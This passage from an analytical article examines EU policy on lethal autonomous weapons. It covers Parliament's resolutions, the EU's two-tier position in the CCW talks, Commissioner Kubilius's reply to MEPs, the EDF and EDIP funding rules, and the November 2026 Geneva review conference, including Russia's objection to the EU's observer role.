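Much of the apparent change comes from inconsistent terminology. The 2018 resolution called for a ban on systems "enabling strikes to be carried out without meaningful human control", so it did not cover weapons under such control either. In 2021 MEPs sometimes used "lethal autonomous weapon systems" for the weapons they wanted to prohibit and sometimes for weapons that a person could lawfully control. This made their demand less clear and gave governments a passage to quote in defence of controlled use. On 17 February 2022, in a resolution on defence policy,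 MEPs again insisted on negotiations on a binding treaty prohibiting fully autonomous weapons.

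## The Kallas years: a question on the UN talks answered by the Defence Commissioner

Kaja Kallas inherited a more developed EU position than Josep Borrell had. On 15 November 2024, about two weeks before she took office, the European Union (2024) submitted a working paper to the annual meeting of the CCW parties in Geneva. The EU supported a "two-tier" approach to autonomous weapons and wanted the expert group to fulfil its mandate "preferably before the end of 2025". It spoke for all 27 member states, joined by Albania, Iceland, Moldova, Montenegro and North Macedonia.

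### Two tiers and a target date

Under the two-tier approach, states would prohibit weapons that nobody can use in line with the laws of war. One example might be a drone so unpredictable that its commander cannot tell whether it will attack soldiers or civilians. States would regulate other weapons with autonomous features, such as a munition that an operator confines to a small area, a short time and one type of target.

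EU diplomats had already endorsed the distinction in the EEAS's *EU Lines to Take*, speaking notes for a session of the expert group held after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. That endorsement went further than Mogherini's four points in 2018. But the EU did not call for a new treaty in either text. It came closest in the 2024 paper, where it recalled that expertise gathered in the CCW had led to a ban on blinding laser weapons.

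Using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war is already illegal, so a prohibition adds little unless governments specify which features put a weapon in the first tier. The EU named no such features in either text. It also did not say how much human control is enough, asking only for "appropriate levels".

In 2025 the EU sent the UN its views on military AI in general. The *Joint EU Reply to UNGA Resolution 79/239* repeated that people must always retain judgement and control over the use of force. The EU saw military advantages in AI, such as faster analysis of satellite images and cheaper maintenance, but warned that AI also speeds up the cycle in which armed forces observe a situation, decide and act. That could cause misunderstandings and unintended escalation, and it makes human control harder to keep. The reply explains the problem better than the Geneva papers do, because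 it shows why a person formally in charge may have no time to decide anything. But the only remedy the EU proposed was international cooperation to study the effects of military AI and "possible governance frameworks".

The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, eight months later than the EU had wanted but within its mandate, which ran until the end of that year. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, had been revising a draft known as the "rolling text" since 2024. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a page by Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project of the Stop Killer Robots campaign.

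### João Oliveira's question to the Council

João Oliveira, a Portuguese MEP of the Left group, asked the Council about the subject in question E-002646/2024, "Use of lethal autonomous weapons systems". The member states' ambassadors received a draft reply, document 7530/25, with three other draft replies on 11 April 2025. The presidency planned to have all four adopted by silence procedure, according to the Council of the European Union's *Replies to questions for written answer submitted to the Council* (2025).

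Oliveira had tabled the question in 2024, so he had been waiting at least 14 weeks for an answer due within six. The delay was not limited to his subject, as the same list included a priority question from 2024 on cooperation with a European gendarmerie force, which should have been answered within three weeks.

The Council's note gives the titles and document numbers but not the texts. The reply probably stayed close to what all 27 governments had accepted in Geneva five months earlier.

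### Three questions to Kallas

On 6 February 2026 fourteen MEPs put question E-000484/2026 to the High Representative. Five belonged to the Left, three to the Socialists, two to the Greens and four to no political group. Tamburrano, Della Valle and colleagues (2026) warned in *Sistemi di armi letali autonomi controllati dall'IA. Non perdiamo la nostra umanità* that AI would enable weapons to decide whom to kill and when, and that lawmakers who waited would have to catch up.

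Andrius Kubilius, the Defence Commissioner, replied for the Commission on 16 April, almost ten weeks later. Borrell had answered a similar question himself. Kallas shares responsibility for the reply as a member of the Commission, but she did not give it as High Representative.

The MEPs first asked what the EU delegation had contributed at the UN meetings, and what position it had taken on an international agreement to ban or regulate autonomous weapons. They cited the expert group's 2025 sessions in footnotes. Kubilius (2026) replied that the EU institutions work out the EU's position with the member states, which decide unanimously on foreign policy, and that the EU then presents it to the expert group. He did not say what the position was.

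Kubilius did not answer the question, and confidentiality cannot explain why. The EU had published its position 17 months earlier, and he could have said in one sentence that it supports the two-tier approach and wants people to keep control over the use of force. He said that the group was due to make a recommendation at the CCW review conference in November 2026, but he did not mention the 2025 target, which had already passed. He also dated the group to 2014, two years too early.

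In their second question, the MEPs asked whether the EU institutions had since instructed the delegation to continue working on lethal autonomous weapons and, if so, on which ones. Kubilius did not answer. The MEPs' wording made the question easy to avoid, because EU diplomats negotiate rules and do not work on particular weapons, but he could still have said whether the delegation had new instructions for 2026.

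Finally, the MEPs asked whether the Commission would propose that member states give up lethal autonomous weapons or at least regulate them strictly. Kubilius replied that the member states are responsible for complying with international humanitarian law and for ratifying treaties. That suggests the answer was no, but he never said so. The reply also missed the point of the question, since the MEPs had acknowledged that national security is a matter for the member states and were asking for a proposal, which governments could have rejected.

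The choice of respondent matters most here because a High Representative can propose a common position on autonomous weapons to the Council, as Parliament had demanded in 2018, while a Defence Commissioner has no such role in foreign policy. In the Commission's defence, the MEPs had asked what "the Commission" intended to do, even though they addressed the question to Kallas under both her titles. A question about her own intentions as High Representative would have been harder to pass to a colleague.

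Under Parliament's six-month rule, the reply could also block similar questions to the same addressee until mid-October, a month before the review conference.

In its May 2026 follow-up to Parliament's January resolution on drones, the European Commission (2026) did speak for the High Representative as well. Both shared Parliament's concern about the drones and drone parts that Russia obtains from other countries, and pointed to EU sanctions and export controls, including a longer list of banned goods from January. These measures can limit how many drones Russia has, but they affect remotely piloted and autonomous models alike.

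### Two funding rules with different tests

Kubilius was most specific about EU funding for the defence industry, a part of his portfolio that the MEPs had not asked about. He said EU defence industry programmes do not finance products prohibited by international law, and he cited additional rules on autonomous weapons in two of the programmes.

The first is the European Defence Fund's exclusion. Kubilius referred only to "human control", where the regulation has "meaningful human control". Without "meaningful", a weapon might avoid the exclusion if an operator only had a button to approve each target. The Italian translation of the reply may have dropped the word, but Breton and Borrell had also paraphrased the rule loosely.

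The second rule is in Regulation (EU) 2025/2643, which set up the European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP) to support the production and joint purchase of military equipment. According to Kubilius, EDIP cannot finance lethal autonomous systems that operate outside a responsible chain of human command and control, or that cannot comply with the principles of international humanitarian law.

The EDF rule concerns whether a person can control the decisions to choose a target and attack it. The first part of the EDIP rule instead concerns responsibility within an army, specifically whether the weapon operates under someone's command. This may be true even if that person does not know what the weapon will hit. The second part of the EDIP rule resembles the first tier of the EU's position in Geneva.

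For example, the hypothetical drone that hunts enemy soldiers without a radio link should normally be refused EDF funding, but the consortium would have a better case under EDIP. An officer orders the launch and is responsible for it, so the drone arguably stays within the chain of command. The consortium would still have to show that the drone can comply with the laws of war, for instance by sparing soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

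The EDIP rule can also be stricter than the EDF exclusion. Suppose a unit leaves a weapon beside a road to destroy uncrewed vehicles, and the weapon keeps attacking them for months with nobody supervising it. The EDF exclusion does not apply, because the weapon does not strike humans. In Kubilius's account, the EDIP rule is not limited to weapons that strike humans, so it could rule this one out.

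The EDF funds research and development, while EDIP supports production. A government could therefore develop the drone with its own money, and a manufacturer could then seek EDIP support to build it. Whether that would work depends on the regulation's exact wording and how strictly the Commission interprets "chain of command".

### The November 2026 review conference

The recommendation Kubilius mentioned was meant for the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which began in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Governments came with the "elements" the expert group had adopted in September. These describe a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator intervening. They exclude cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing.

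The elements also list precautions, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report drawing on the conference documents. Armed forces should use the weapons under responsible human command and control, limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and be able to stop a weapon where feasible. They should also guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily.

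The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, criticised the group for largely confirming general principles. The ICRC wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that behave unpredictably. The second prohibition had wide support, but the final text omitted it. This was a significant loss for the EU because a ban on unpredictable weapons would have given the first tier some content.

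EU governments disagreed on the next step. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reported in October that Austria, Belgium and Ireland had joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing negotiations on a new protocol. All but Panama had belonged to the cross-regional group that Austria, Belgium and Ireland chose in 2020 over acting under an EU label. Ireland was therefore asking for a treaty in its own name while it held the Council presidency in November 2026.

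The seven countries argued that governments should settle the remaining issues in negotiations instead of repeating the same discussion. The United States wanted a non-binding document, which states could apply at once and revise as technology changed. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armed forces use them properly. Some systems may reduce that danger, but this is not a reason to oppose a ban limited to weapons that cannot be used lawfully.

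The table compares the main proposals with the decision, as 日本時事新聞 reported them.

| Proposal or decision | What the expert group would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Ireland and four others | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
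| Proposal in the conference documents | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 days a year |

The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November. Governments agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), they used this wording because Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) also blames Russia for the outcome. Swissinfo, the Swiss public broadcaster's international service, reported that nearly 100 countries had supported negotiations on a binding ban and named the United States among the opponents. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes Swissinfo's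 report and a Swiss foreign ministry statement welcoming "a significant step forward".

The ministry has some reason for optimism, though a Swiss ambassador chaired the conference. Since 2023 the expert group had worked only on elements of an instrument, and it must now write the instrument itself. It must also recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. But the group again decides by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block that recommendation in 2028. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity.

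### Russia's objection to the EU

The EU is only an observer in the CCW, although all its member states are parties. It has attended since the first review conference in 1995 and can normally speak, but only if the parties agree. In the week before the conference, Russia withheld its consent at two other CCW meetings, which ended without adopting their agendas. Russia wanted to confine observers to a single slot at the end of the day and to end that slot if any party complained that a speaker was being political.

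Russia was aiming mainly at the EU. Its representative accused the EU of having "continued to abuse its status as an observer" (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). Ireland replied that Russia's conditions amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Germany and other EU members objected that the conditions would give one delegation powers belonging to the conference president. The United States, the United Kingdom and Panama also opposed the conditions.

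The EU had indeed used its time in the CCW to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. In the 2024 working paper, it devoted one of eleven paragraphs to autonomous weapons and another to Russia's war. But in the paragraph on the war, it criticised Russia's use of anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and rockets, which are relevant to a meeting about conventional weapons.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the review conference, and the parties never adopted one. They lost time to the dispute, but they probably would not have agreed on a mandate to negotiate a treaty anyway, since Russia and the United States opposed one.

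Governments that want a treaty have other options. On 29 October the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which decides by majority, urged the CCW parties to move to negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, and no EU country voted against. Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, called for a parallel process outside the CCW, like those that produced the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. A parallel process would be awkward for the EU, which has described the CCW as the right forum since Mogherini's time. EU governments would have to agree unanimously to change that position. The expert group's next session in Geneva begins on 1 March 2027.
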